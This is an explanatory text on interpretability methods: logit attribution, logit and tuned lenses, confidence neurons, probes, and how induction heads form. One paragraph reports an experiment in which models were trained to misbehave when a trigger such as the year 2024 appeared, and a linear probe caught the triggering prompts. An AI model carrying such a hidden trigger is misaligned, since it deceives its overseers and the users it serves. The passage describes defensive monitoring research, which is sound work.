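$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions declined}}$$

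A model's guessing rate is the share of the questions it could not answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer anyway. The rate varies widely among the leading models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rates, at 4% each. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, at 79%, but its guessing rate is about 57%. Its net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, out of the 21% it does not get right.

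The rate can change quickly between releases. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. In October, it removed questions that had become too easy from the test and corrected ambiguous ones, so the 51% is not directly comparable with rates on the current version.

The guessing rate does not measure calibration error, because its formula contains no confidence scores. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions on a test, states 60% confidence in each answer, and gets 60 right. Its guessing rate is 100%, the highest possible, but its calibration error is zero. A second model declines 30 of the questions, answers the other 70 with 100% confidence, and also gets 60 right. Its guessing rate is 25%, but it is overconfident by 14 points on the questions it answers.

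The rate is also a poor guide to how often a model is wrong overall. Claude Fable 5.2 has a high rate even though it answers only about one question in eight wrongly, while the very small LFM3-1.7B has a rate of only 8%. A model can reach a low rate by declining most questions, and its rate rises if it learns the answers to questions it used to decline, even if it makes no new mistakes.

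## Reading a prediction as it forms inside the model

A model's logits are computed from its last residual-stream vector, however the model was trained. That vector is a running sum, so anyone with an open model can trace how much each part of the sum contributes to a logit. A researcher can also apply the model's last step, which turns the final vector into probabilities, to the stream at an earlier layer. This gives a rough picture of the prediction before it is finished.

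### Splitting a logit into contributions

The inner product of a token's unembedding row with a sum equals the sum of the inner products with its parts, so the logit splits into one contribution for each component of the model. Researchers usually split the difference between two logits instead, because only differences affect the probabilities. Let $v$ be the row for "Paris" minus the row for "Lyon", let $c_i$ be the output of component $i$, and let $f$ be the number by which the model divides the vector to bring it to a standard size. Then

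$$z_{\text{Paris}} - z_{\text{Lyon}} = \sum_i \frac{c_i \cdot v}{f}$$

This method is called direct logit attribution. Suppose the logit for "Paris" is 3.0 higher than the logit for "Lyon", as in the toy example. A feed-forward layer in the middle of the model contributes +2.0 to this difference, an attention head in a later layer +1.5, and the last layer −0.5, while everything else adds up to zero. Logit differences are log-odds, so a contribution of c multiplies the odds of "Paris" against "Lyon" by e^c. The three factors are about 7.4, 4.5 and 0.61, and their product is about 20.

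The split is exact for the prediction the model made, but it only approximates what would happen without one of the components, because the divisor $f$ depends on the size of the whole vector and removing a component changes it. If $f$ was 2, the contributions before division were 4, 3 and −1. Removing the feed-forward layer's contribution of 4 leaves 2. Dividing by the old $f$ gives a difference of 1.0, which matches the split. But if the smaller vector has a divisor of 1.6, the difference is 1.25, so removing the layer lowers the difference by 1.75 points instead of 2.0.

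Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, separate the two effects. If $c$ is the part removed, $h'$ the vector that remains and $f'$ its divisor, the logit difference falls by

$$\underbrace{\frac{c \cdot v}{f}}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{h' \cdot v \left(\frac{1}{f} - \frac{1}{f'}\right)}_{\text{indirect}}$$

In the example, the direct effect is 2.0 and the indirect effect is −0.25. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted sentences from the prompts of open Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, the indirect effect was 6% to 16% as large as the direct effect and had the opposite sign in about half the cases.

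A component's contribution can also differ from its causal effect, because components depend on one another. The feed-forward layer may have added 2.0 only because an earlier attention head had brought information about "France" to the last position. Removing that head would then eliminate the 2.0, even though the head's own contribution could be zero. Conversely, removing a component with a large contribution can have little effect if later components compensate. To find out what a component does, researchers have to change or remove it and run the rest of the model again.

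### The logit lens

In 2020 a blogger known as nostalgebraist proposed applying the model's last step to the residual stream at every layer. If $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, the logit lens is

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\bigr)$$

The logit lens uses the same sum as direct logit attribution, but reads the running total instead of the separate terms. If we ignore the changing divisor, the lens would show "Paris" and "Lyon" tied at first. "Paris" would then lead by 2.0 after the middle feed-forward layer, by 3.5 after the attention head, and by 3.0 at the end.

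In five open models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, Chlenski and colleagues found that the lens's probabilities came close to the model's final ones only in the last one to three layers. On true-or-false questions, right answers became distinguishable from wrong ones only in the second half of the model.

In early layers the top token is often nonsense. After "The capital of France is", for instance, it might be a rare word fragment unrelated to France or to English grammar. One reason is that the early vector contains little more than the identity of the current token, here "is". The other is that the logit lens assumes that every layer stores information in the same directions as the last one. Training fits the unembedding matrix only to final vectors, and earlier layers can represent the same information differently. When the vector doesn't suit the matrix, the top token is more or less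 arbitrary, and it is usually rare because most tokens in the vocabulary are rare. On some models, such as BLOOM and OPT, the logit lens fails entirely, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026).

### The tuned lens

Nora Belrose and colleagues addressed this mismatch in 2023 by learning a correction for each layer. The tuned lens multiplies the vector by a matrix $A_\ell$ and adds a vector $b_\ell$ before it applies the last step:

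$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\bigr)$$

Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the KL divergence between the model's final probabilities and the lens's output.

For the prompt about France, the tuned lens would typically show a common token such as "the" in the early layers and "Paris" later. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) gives two real readouts from Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. When the model had to label the sentiment of a text, the top token was a line break for much of the first half and "positive" from about layer 19. On a multiple-choice question, the letter "B" was the top token by layer 21.

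Training a lens to match the model's final answer has a drawback, because it rewards the lens for showing that answer as early as possible, even if the model is still computing something else. One example, from Neuronpedia's interactive demonstration *Jacobian Lens*, is the question of how many legs the animal that spins webs has. To answer "eight", a model presumably has to represent "spider" first, but training doesn't reward a tuned lens for showing "spider". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report evidence in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the tuned lens skips such intermediate steps more than the logit lens does.

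Researchers at Anthropic proposed a newer method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures how a small change to a layer's vector would affect the final vectors at the current and later positions, and averages this effect over a thousand prompts. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. But the lens showed words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts" in the middle layers, and the next token replaced them only in the last few layers. A middle-layer vector can therefore contain much besides a prediction of the next token.

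The Jacobian lens gives noisy readouts in roughly the first third of the model. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) also notes that an average effect may not resemble the effect in any single case. *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the method on an older, much smaller model.

### From common words to specific ones

Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to follow predictions through four open models: GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They cut Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded the top token after every layer. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time. About 80% of these early choices had changed by the last layer, where only about a third of the model's predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens.

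Some predictions settled much earlier than others. Words like "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. For correct factual answers of three tokens, such as "New York City", the first token emerged around layer 27 of Pythia 6.9B, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once "New" is in the context, "York" is much easier to predict.

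They describe the overall pattern as "guess-then-refine": with little context available, the model first proposes common words, and later layers replace them. But the common words could also come from the lens. The penalty used to train it gives frequent tokens the most weight, so it might learn to favour them whatever the vector contains. Gupta and colleagues tested this in two ways:

1. They compared the average probability of each token under the lens with its average in the final layer. The two matched closely, whereas the logit lens gave frequent tokens far too little probability in early layers.
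2. They trained a new lens in which the token "the" counted for a thousandth of its normal weight. In the early layers of Pythia 6.9B, "the" was still the second most common top token, as it had been before.

The first test is weak because a tuned lens could pass it perfectly even if early vectors contained no information about the next token. In that case, the lens would do best by outputting each token's average probability every time, so its top token would always be a common one. The second test is better evidence that the early vectors themselves favour "the", but it covers only one token. The results show fairly clearly that early vectors don't yet identify the final token in a form the lens can read. It is less certain whether the model makes a "guess" at that stage.

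In an experiment that doesn't depend on any lens, they took the vector at the answer position while Pythia 6.9B was processing a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while the model was processing a multiple-choice question. When they did this at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but at a late layer it answered "positive" or "negative", so the type of answer becomes fixed partway through the model. The tuned lens predicted well where this change happens for three of the four models. For Llama 3 8B it placed the change too late, partly because "neutral", which was not an allowed answer, ranked among the top tokens.

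*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) uses the tuned lens to compare how right and wrong answers form in five models, on multiple-choice questions from eleven datasets. In both cases, the probability of the chosen letter jumped at about the same layers, though it ended up lower for wrong answers. Models tended to settle on wrong answers slightly later. The correlation between settling later and being wrong was positive in 81 of 85 combinations of model and test, but it never reached 0.5, so the layer at which an answer settles is a poor warning sign of an error.

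### Neurons that adjust confidence

Normalisation complicates logit attribution, but it also lets a model control its confidence. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last feed-forward layer, where each neuron is one number in the expanded vector that the layer computes before compressing it again. Some, called entropy neurons, have large output weights yet barely change any logit directly.

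An entropy neuron adds to the residual stream in directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. This makes the vector longer, so the normalisation divides every component by a larger number, and the gaps between the logits shrink. The effect resembles a higher temperature. Doubling the divisor would change the toy probabilities exactly as a temperature of 2 does, without changing the order of the tokens.

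To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's value with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, once with the divisor free to change and once with it held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two measurements did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases fixing the divisor left only a small fraction of the effect. Direct logit attribution would largely miss such neurons.

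One of these neurons seems to hedge against confident mistakes. In one web text, GPT-2 Small wrongly predicted with high confidence that "Mes" would continue as "Mesotherapy", and the neuron's activity reduced the penalty for the error. When the model's predictions were right, the neuron made them slightly worse. The neuron also lowered the model's confidence in texts where the same 100 tokens appeared twice. Capping the neuron at its average value from the first appearance cut the entropy of the model's predictions during the repeat by up to 70%.

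A second group, token-frequency neurons, changes the logits directly, in proportion to the logarithm of each token's overall frequency. Suppose "the" is 5,000 times as frequent as "Lyon". A neuron that adds 0.1 times the log frequency to every logit multiplies the odds of "the" against "Lyon" by $5000^{0.1}$, or about 2.3. These neurons can move the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies, which are a reasonable fallback when the context is uninformative.

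On average, Pythia 410M favoured common tokens more than their frequency justified. One of its neurons moved predictions closer to the actual token frequencies by lowering the logits of common tokens.

Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several model families, including Llama 2 7B, and token-frequency neurons in three small models. They measured loss and entropy, so it remains unclear how much these neurons contribute to the good calibration of base models.

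### What the logits reveal about an image

The final logits also contain information that has little to do with the answer. In *What do your logits know?*, an Apple study, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three open vision-language models: Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B. Each prompt asked for a one-word answer on whether the image contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere. Most of the image was irrelevant to the question.

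The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal numbers or outputs. They tested the probes on images not used to train them. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-11B on computer-generated scenes with three to ten objects. The first three properties belong to the object in the question, and the last column gives the average error in predicting the number of other objects.

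| Information given to the probe | Colour | Material | Size | Error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 50% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Residual stream at the best layer | 78% | 78% | 83% | 0.73 |
| Tuned-lens values for "yes" and "no" at every layer | 66% | 66% | 73% | 1.32 |
| Final logits for "yes" and "no" | 14% | 51% | 55% | 1.78 |
| About 80 top final logits | 75% | 65% | 72% | 1.18 |
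| About 600 top final logits | 78% | 76% | 81% | 0.88 |
| Only the 20 highest logits for each image | 36% | 60% | 66% | 1.59 |

A probe recovers almost nothing about the object from the logits for "yes" and "no" alone. With about 80 logits, it recovers roughly as much as it does from the same number of tuned-lens values, which require access to the inside of the model. With 600, it recovers nearly as much about the object's own properties as it does from the full residual stream.

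Some of this information came from the question. Most questions contained an adjective such as "blue", so the colour column overstates how much leaked from the image. When Fedzechkina and colleagues separated the properties mentioned in the question from those that were not, probes could still recover the unmentioned ones, though less accurately.

Fedzechkina and colleagues conclude that commercial services expose enough logits for outsiders to recover such information, but their results for 20 logits, the limit at OpenAI and Google, support a weaker claim. In one test, a probe had to detect whether an ordinary photograph included a person when the question was about something else. It was right in 93% to 94% of cases using the residual stream, but in only 58% to 62% using the 20 visible logits, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider would also need labelled images to train the probe.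 On the generated scenes, 100 queries were enough to beat guessing, and the gains from more data began to level off at about 5,000.

### Information that is present and information that is used

A successful probe shows that a vector or a list of logits contains some information, but not that the model uses it. When a model is asked whether a scene contains a blue sphere, a probe can recover the number of other objects from the top logits, although that number should have no bearing on the answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues report that such properties do not change the probability of "yes" or "no". Similarly, the classifier that Ahdritz and colleagues trained to tell missing knowledge from varied text found a signal in the small model's vectors, but the model may never use that signal.

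A powerful enough probe can find meaningless patterns. As a safeguard, Barez and colleagues describe training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is only weak evidence about the model.

Showing that a model uses some information requires an intervention. One method removes the information and checks whether the output changes. If a probe reads a property along the direction $w$, the researcher subtracts the part of the vector $h$ that lies in that direction:

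$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

A change in the model's answers suggests it was using the property, provided the subtraction did not damage anything else. If the answers stay the same, the model may still hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Another method, activation patching, copies the relevant part of one input's vector into another's and tests whether the output changes to match. The swap between sentiment and multiple-choice questions was a similar experiment, but it replaced the whole vector.

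Attention weights need the same care, because they can be a poor guide to which text a model relies on. Chlenski and colleagues tested this using passages followed by true-or-false questions. One model's average attention to each sentence typically explained about 0.2% of the variation in how another model's answer changed when the researchers deleted that sentence. By comparison, one model's responses to the deletions explained 45% of the variation in another's. These figures compare different models, but attention patterns were very similar across the open models, so differences in attention cannot account for much of the gap.

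A safety monitor can use information that a probe finds inside a model as a warning, even if the model itself never uses that information. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on models that developers had trained to misbehave when a trigger, such as the year 2024, appeared in the prompt. A simple linear probe almost perfectly separated the prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from those that would not.

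## How an induction head works

An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later reaches "Marie" again, the head makes "Curie" more likely as the next token. It is one of the few parts of a language model whose computation people can trace from the input tokens to a logit. Elhage and colleagues worked out the steps in small models with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers.

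### From "Marie" back to "Curie"

Take the text "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. In 1903, Marie" and suppose that every word and punctuation mark is one token. Two attention heads in different layers together predict what follows the second "Marie":

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the position just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The residual stream at "Curie" then records both that this token is "Curie" and that the token before it was "Marie".
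2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "Marie". This query matches any position whose record of the preceding token is "Marie".
3. The key at "Curie" matches, so that position gets most of the head's attention.
4. The head copies "Curie" to the current position, and its output raises the logit of "Curie".

Suppose the matching score is 6 at "Curie" and 0 at the other ten positions. The softmax then gives "Curie" 98% of the attention. If the score were 2, "Curie" would get 42%, and the head would copy a blend of many tokens. Suppose the head also adds 3 to the logit of "Curie" and leaves the other logits unchanged. The odds of "Curie" rise by a factor of about 20, so a probability of 10% becomes 69%.

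If the current token has not occurred before, the head has nothing to match. In the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, the head then attended to a special token at the start of the text and did nothing.

The same two heads work for any pair of tokens, because their weights contain a rule for matching and copying instead of a list of pairs. They can also repeat longer sequences one token at a time. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the logit of "sat". Once "sat" is added to the text, the head raises the logit of "on".

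### Where to look and what to copy

Elhage and colleagues call the half of a head that decides where to look, made from the query and key weights, the QK circuit. The half that decides what to write, made from the value and output weights, is the OV circuit. If $h_i$ is the residual-stream vector at the current position and $h_j$ the vector at an earlier one, then, apart from a scaling factor,

$$\text{score}_{ij} = (W_Q h_i) \cdot (W_K h_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, W_O W_V h_j$$

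where $a_{ij}$ is the attention that the softmax computes from the scores.

In an induction head, the QK circuit should give a high score when the current token matches the token recorded as preceding position $j$. The OV circuit should raise the logit of the token at position $j$. Elhage and colleagues checked both properties from the weights, using eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue here means that some combination of tokens raises its own scores. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but in every induction head in their model, both circuits had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues. The test is imperfect because some individual tokens can still lower their own scores even when all the eigenvalues are positive.

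Two heads compose when the later head uses what the earlier head wrote. An induction head relies on K-composition, in which the earlier head's output changes the later head's keys. In Q-composition, the output changes the later head's queries. In V-composition, it changes the values, so information moves from one position to another and then to a third.

### Why one layer is not enough

All the heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them has written to it. In a one-layer model, the vector at "Curie" therefore contains only the token "Curie" and perhaps its position. It doesn't record that "Marie" came before, so a query from the second "Marie" has nothing to match. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites a theoretical result from 2024 that a single layer can do this task only if the model is exponentially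 wider.

One-layer models learn a cruder kind of copying. Elhage and colleagues found that they store rules called skip-trigrams, which link an earlier token, the current token and a likely next token. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", "mind" becomes more likely to come next. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied earlier tokens to places where they seemed plausible. Such a head could link "Marie" to "Curie" only if it had learned from the training text that the two go together.

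Skip-trigrams also cause odd mistakes. Suppose one head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and raises the logits of "mind" and "bay" each time. It then supports "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but also "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". The OV circuit receives only the token "keep", so its effect cannot depend on which word the head attended from.

### The induction score

Researchers usually find induction heads in larger models by looking at what the heads do on random text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and raises that token's logit. Random tokens make this a strict test because the model cannot rely on which words usually go together.

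The induction score, also called the prefix-matching score, measures the attention. For a sequence of $N$ tokens shown twice in a row,

$$I = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{t=1}^{N-1} a_{N+t,\,t+1}$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the head's attention from position $i$ to position $j$. If the sequence is "D G B K D G B K", the formula takes the attention from the second "D" to the first "G", from the second "G" to the first "B", and from the second "B" to the first "K". Values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would give a score of 0.8. Aoyama and colleagues use 50 random tokens, for which a head that spreads its attention evenly would score about 0.014.

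Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, computed the score with 1,000 common tokens for models with 7 to 9 billion weights from four open families. Their averages over heads range from 0.26 for Qwen2.5 7B to 0.54 for the base version of Mistral 7B. These averages are hard to reconcile with the formula, because a typical head would have to put a quarter to a half of its attention on one position out of more than a thousand. Attention spread evenly would put less than 0.001 on each position. The published scores may be on a different scale, though they could still rank the heads correctly.

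An ablation experiment supports the ranking. Bajaj and colleagues showed each model 500 words in random order, repeated the word from the middle of the list, and measured the probability the model gave to the word that had followed it. In the post-trained Qwen2.5 7B, this probability fell from 0.42% with one high-scoring head switched off to 0.02% with 100 switched off. In the post-trained Mistral 7B, it fell from 4.3% to 1.4%. Switching off random heads usually raised the probability. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception because its probability was only about 0.06% throughout, which left almost nothing for the ablation to reduce.

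The induction score measures only where a head attends. Aoyama and colleagues used direct logit attribution to test whether a head also copies, and found that the two measures were highly correlated.

### From copying to frequencies

Suppose token A has appeared four times in a prompt, followed three times by B and once by C, and now appears again. The previous-token head has marked the position after each earlier A with "preceded by A". If the induction head divides its attention equally among these four positions, each gets a weight of 0.25, and the head copies an average made up of 0.75 of B and 0.25 of C. These are the frequencies with which B and C followed A in the prompt.

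In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) called heads that do this "statistical induction heads". They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the chances of the next symbol depend only on the current symbol. Each training sequence came from a new chain with its own random probabilities, so the models could not rely on memorised frequencies. During training, the models first gave every symbol the same probability, then used each symbol's overall frequency in the context, and finally switched quite suddenly to counting which symbols had followed earlier occurrences of the current one.

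With so few observations, the raw frequency isn't the best estimate. If all sets of probabilities were equally likely beforehand, the best estimate after seeing B follow A $c$ times out of $n$, with $k$ possible symbols, is

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{c + 1}{n + k}$$

For three symbols, this gives the following:

| Times B, C and A followed A | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 and 0 | 57.1% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
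| 30, 10 and 0 | 72.1% | 25.6% | 2.3% |
| 300, 100 and 0 | 74.7% | 25.1% | 0.2% |

The estimate approaches 75% and 25% as the evidence accumulates.

A language model also has to turn the copied average into logits. If the head added 0.75 to the logit of B and 0.25 to the logit of C, the difference would be 0.5 and the odds would be only 1.6 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. Multiplying the output by 2.2 would correct this case but turn a true ratio of 9 to 1 into 5.8 to 1. The correct logits depend on the logarithms of the frequencies, which a plain average does not provide. The models that Edelman and colleagues trained nevertheless came close to the best possible predictions, though most of the experiments used only two or three symbols.

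A probability produced this way is easier to interpret than most next-token probabilities because we can identify the sample behind it, which here is the four earlier occurrences of A in the prompt. But in a large model, many other components add to the same logits, so the final probability of B can be far from B's frequency after A in the prompt.

### Counting or recognising

A transformer can also adapt its probabilities to the prompt without counting. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer models on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains with ten symbols each. Because the training sequences reused the same chains, a model could either count what had followed the current symbol or identify the chain and use probabilities stored in its weights.

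The two strategies can give different probabilities for the same prompt. If A was followed by B three times and by C once, counting gives B about 75%. If the model recognises a chain in which B follows A 60% of the time, it should give B 60%. Recognition needs less text to become accurate, but it fails on chains that were not in the training set.

Gibson and colleagues traced how the models carried out each strategy by replacing the information on one internal connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the output probabilities changed. Models that counted used a statistical induction head, in which one attention layer attended to the previous symbol and another attended to the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one.

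In models that recognised chains, the later attention layer spread its attention over the whole sequence. It averaged information about all neighbouring pairs into a single "task vector", which the last feed-forward layer used to produce the prediction. When Gibson and colleagues took this vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the model was processing a sequence from another, the model predicted according to the first chain.

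The strategy depended on the number of chains in training:

| Number of chains | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | To recognise chains |
| About 94 to 7,000 | To count at first, then to recognise chains |
| More than about 7,000 | To count |

The threshold of 94 depends on how fast the two circuits grow relative to each other. Slowing the growth of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold, and giving the model the identity of each chain raised it about tenfold. The threshold of 7,000 seems to reflect how many chains the model can store, but that figure is extrapolated from shorter training. Both thresholds would change with the model's design.

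Circuits other than induction heads can also count. When Gibson and colleagues forced the later attention layer to spread its attention evenly, a wide enough model trained on enough chains still learned to predict well on new ones. Accurate frequencies in a model's output are therefore weak evidence that it contains an induction head, unless someone also examines its attention or weights.

### Why the circuit appears suddenly

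Induction heads form early in training, over a short period. Barez and colleagues place this period between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied. Before then, having seen "Marie Curie" earlier in a text does not help a model's predictions. As the heads form, the model's predictions late in a text improve sharply, and its training loss curve shows a small bump.

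The circuit's parts are of little use separately, which helps explain the sudden change. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, identified three of them:

- attending to the previous token and copying it forward
- matching the current token against those copies
- copying the token found there to the output

As a simplified model, suppose the circuit's strength is the product $abc$ of the strengths of its three parts. If all three are 0.1, the product is 0.001, and raising $a$ to 1 increases it only to 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, the same change raises the product from 0.1 to 1. Training therefore progresses slowly at first, then speeds up because strengthening each part increases the effect of strengthening the others.

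Singh and colleagues tested this in two-layer models that had to label an image after seeing two labelled examples. The loss stayed level for a while, with the model guessing between the two labels, and then fell abruptly. They repeated the training with some parts of the circuit fixed in finished form from the start. With only the previous-token part supplied, the loss still fell abruptly, but after about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. In a test of three parts, when they supplied any two, the remaining one improved smoothly.

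The three parts also explained delays in learning. Using more kinds of image slowed learning of the matching part, while using more labels slowed learning of the copying part. A language model with a larger vocabulary might similarly take longer to learn to copy, though Singh and colleagues did not test this.

Their models formed several induction heads, even though one was enough. Accuracy was about 98% with the strongest head switched off, and also with all the others switched off instead. Ablating a single head can therefore make it look unimportant when other heads are doing the same job.

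### The order in which the parts develop

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a simplified transformer that reads a list of items and their labels and must then give the label of one item. They proved that 19 numbers describe all its weights throughout training. Only three of these became large, corresponding to the three parts of the circuit. When only those three were allowed to change during training, the induction head formed just as well and slightly sooner.

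Copying develops first. An untrained attention head spreads its attention evenly, so it returns an average of everything in the context. This average includes the right label, so copying it to the output already helps a little. Matching develops next, because even an untrained first layer carries a little information about each item to the label after it. Precise attention to the previous token develops last, once copying and matching work and training strongly favors it.

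The time this takes grows with the square of the number of pairs in the context. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that the question always concerns the last pair. Gibson and colleagues used a different task and a different simplified model, but they too found that matching grew faster than attention to the previous symbol. Both grew slowly until the softmax began to concentrate the attention, and then the loss dropped steeply.

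### Timing in natural text

For models trained on ordinary text, Aoyama and colleagues found a formula that predicts when induction heads begin to form. If the program processes $B$ texts of $C$ tokens before each update of the weights, the number of updates needed is

$$U \approx \frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per update, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens, it gives about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens. Differences in these settings may explain why earlier estimates ranged from 64 million tokens to several billion. The predictions correlated with the observed timing at 0.986 in models of 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference.

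Longer contexts thus reduced the number of updates needed, although they slowed learning in the task that Muşat and colleagues used. Longer stretches of natural text make the right token harder to find, but they also provide more tokens per update and more repeated pairs, which seem to outweigh the difficulty. No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

Aoyama and colleagues then varied how often tokens repeated and how reliably a repeated token was followed by the same token as before. Reliability mattered more. When 10% of tokens were repeats, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 10% or 20% of the time. At 10% reliability, they never formed, however common the repeats were.

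The sudden change does not seem to require special training text at that moment. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the training samples that contributed most to induction heads were spread evenly throughout training. Samples from earlier or later stages worked when moved into the period of rapid change, and the heads continued to develop even when 95% of the samples in that period were masked.

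A model can also form induction heads sooner if it starts from weights already trained on other data. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) compares such models with one trained from scratch, using perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy. For a model first trained on English, the advantage peaked at about 30% while it alone had induction heads. Most of this advantage disappeared as the model trained from scratch formed its own induction heads, between about 15 and 30 million words. But a model first trained on artificial bracket sequences had an advantage of about 15% before any of the models had induction heads, so that early advantage must have come from something else.

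## How far induction heads and other circuits explain a model

In 2022 a group at Anthropic proposed that induction heads might account for most of what large models learn from their prompts. Later experiments support only part of that proposal and show that tests of such claims can easily mislead.

### What an explanation has to do

A good explanation of a component describes what the component does and predicts what it will do on new inputs. The explanation also predicts what happens when someone changes or removes the component, and it accounts for most of the behaviour in question.

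Induction heads explain literal copying with a short rule that works even on random tokens the model has never seen together. The explanation also seems to carry over between models. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) calls induction heads promising in this respect because they form at similar stages of training and at similar relative depths. Trott tested the simpler previous-token heads, in nine training runs of each of four Pythia models. Strong attention to the previous token usually appeared after about 1,000 training steps, but the position of the heads varied more. A researcher can therefore expect to find such a head in a new model, but has to search for it.

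The other two requirements call for experiments. Barez and colleagues propose two measures for a circuit, a group of components that together produce a behaviour. If $M$ is the model's score on a task, then

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{without the circuit}}}{M_{\text{whole model}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{circuit alone}}}{M_{\text{whole model}}}$$

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly. With the circuit switched off it answers 20%, and with everything else switched off it answers 56%. The circuit's necessity is 0.75 and its sufficiency is 0.70.

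Sufficiency and necessity can differ widely. If a model contains two complete copies of a circuit, each copy has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0. A component that every computation passes through has a necessity near 1 but explains almost nothing by itself. Barez and colleagues therefore also recommend removing the same number of random components for comparison, and checking whether removing the circuit damages unrelated behaviour.

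### The evidence from 2022

Olsson and colleagues wanted to explain in-context learning, which they measured as the difference in loss between the 500th token of a text and the 50th. If the average loss is 2.6 at the 50th token and 2.2 at the 500th, the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times ($e^{0.4}$) as high at the later position.

Their hypothesis went beyond literal copying. Some heads might match similar tokens as well as identical ones, so that after an earlier "A B", a token resembling A would make a token resembling B more likely. They suggested that heads of this kind carry out most in-context learning in large models. The evidence came from 34 transformers, which they followed through training, and more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. They made six arguments:

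1. Induction heads form in the same short period in which in-context learning improves sharply.
2. Changing the architecture so that the heads form at a different time moves the improvement with them.
3. Switching off induction heads in small models greatly reduces in-context learning.
4. Heads that fit the narrow copying definition also seem to do more abstract kinds of matching.
5. The mechanism in small models could plausibly be adapted to more general matching.
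6. Many measurements change smoothly from small models to large ones, so the mechanism is probably the same.

Olsson and colleagues also graded their own evidence:

| Claim | Small models with attention only | Small models with feed-forward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
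| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Only the third argument uses evidence from removing the heads, and it covers only small models. The evidence for the first would look the same if another component formed at the same time and produced most of the in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged this risk and called their case circumstantial.

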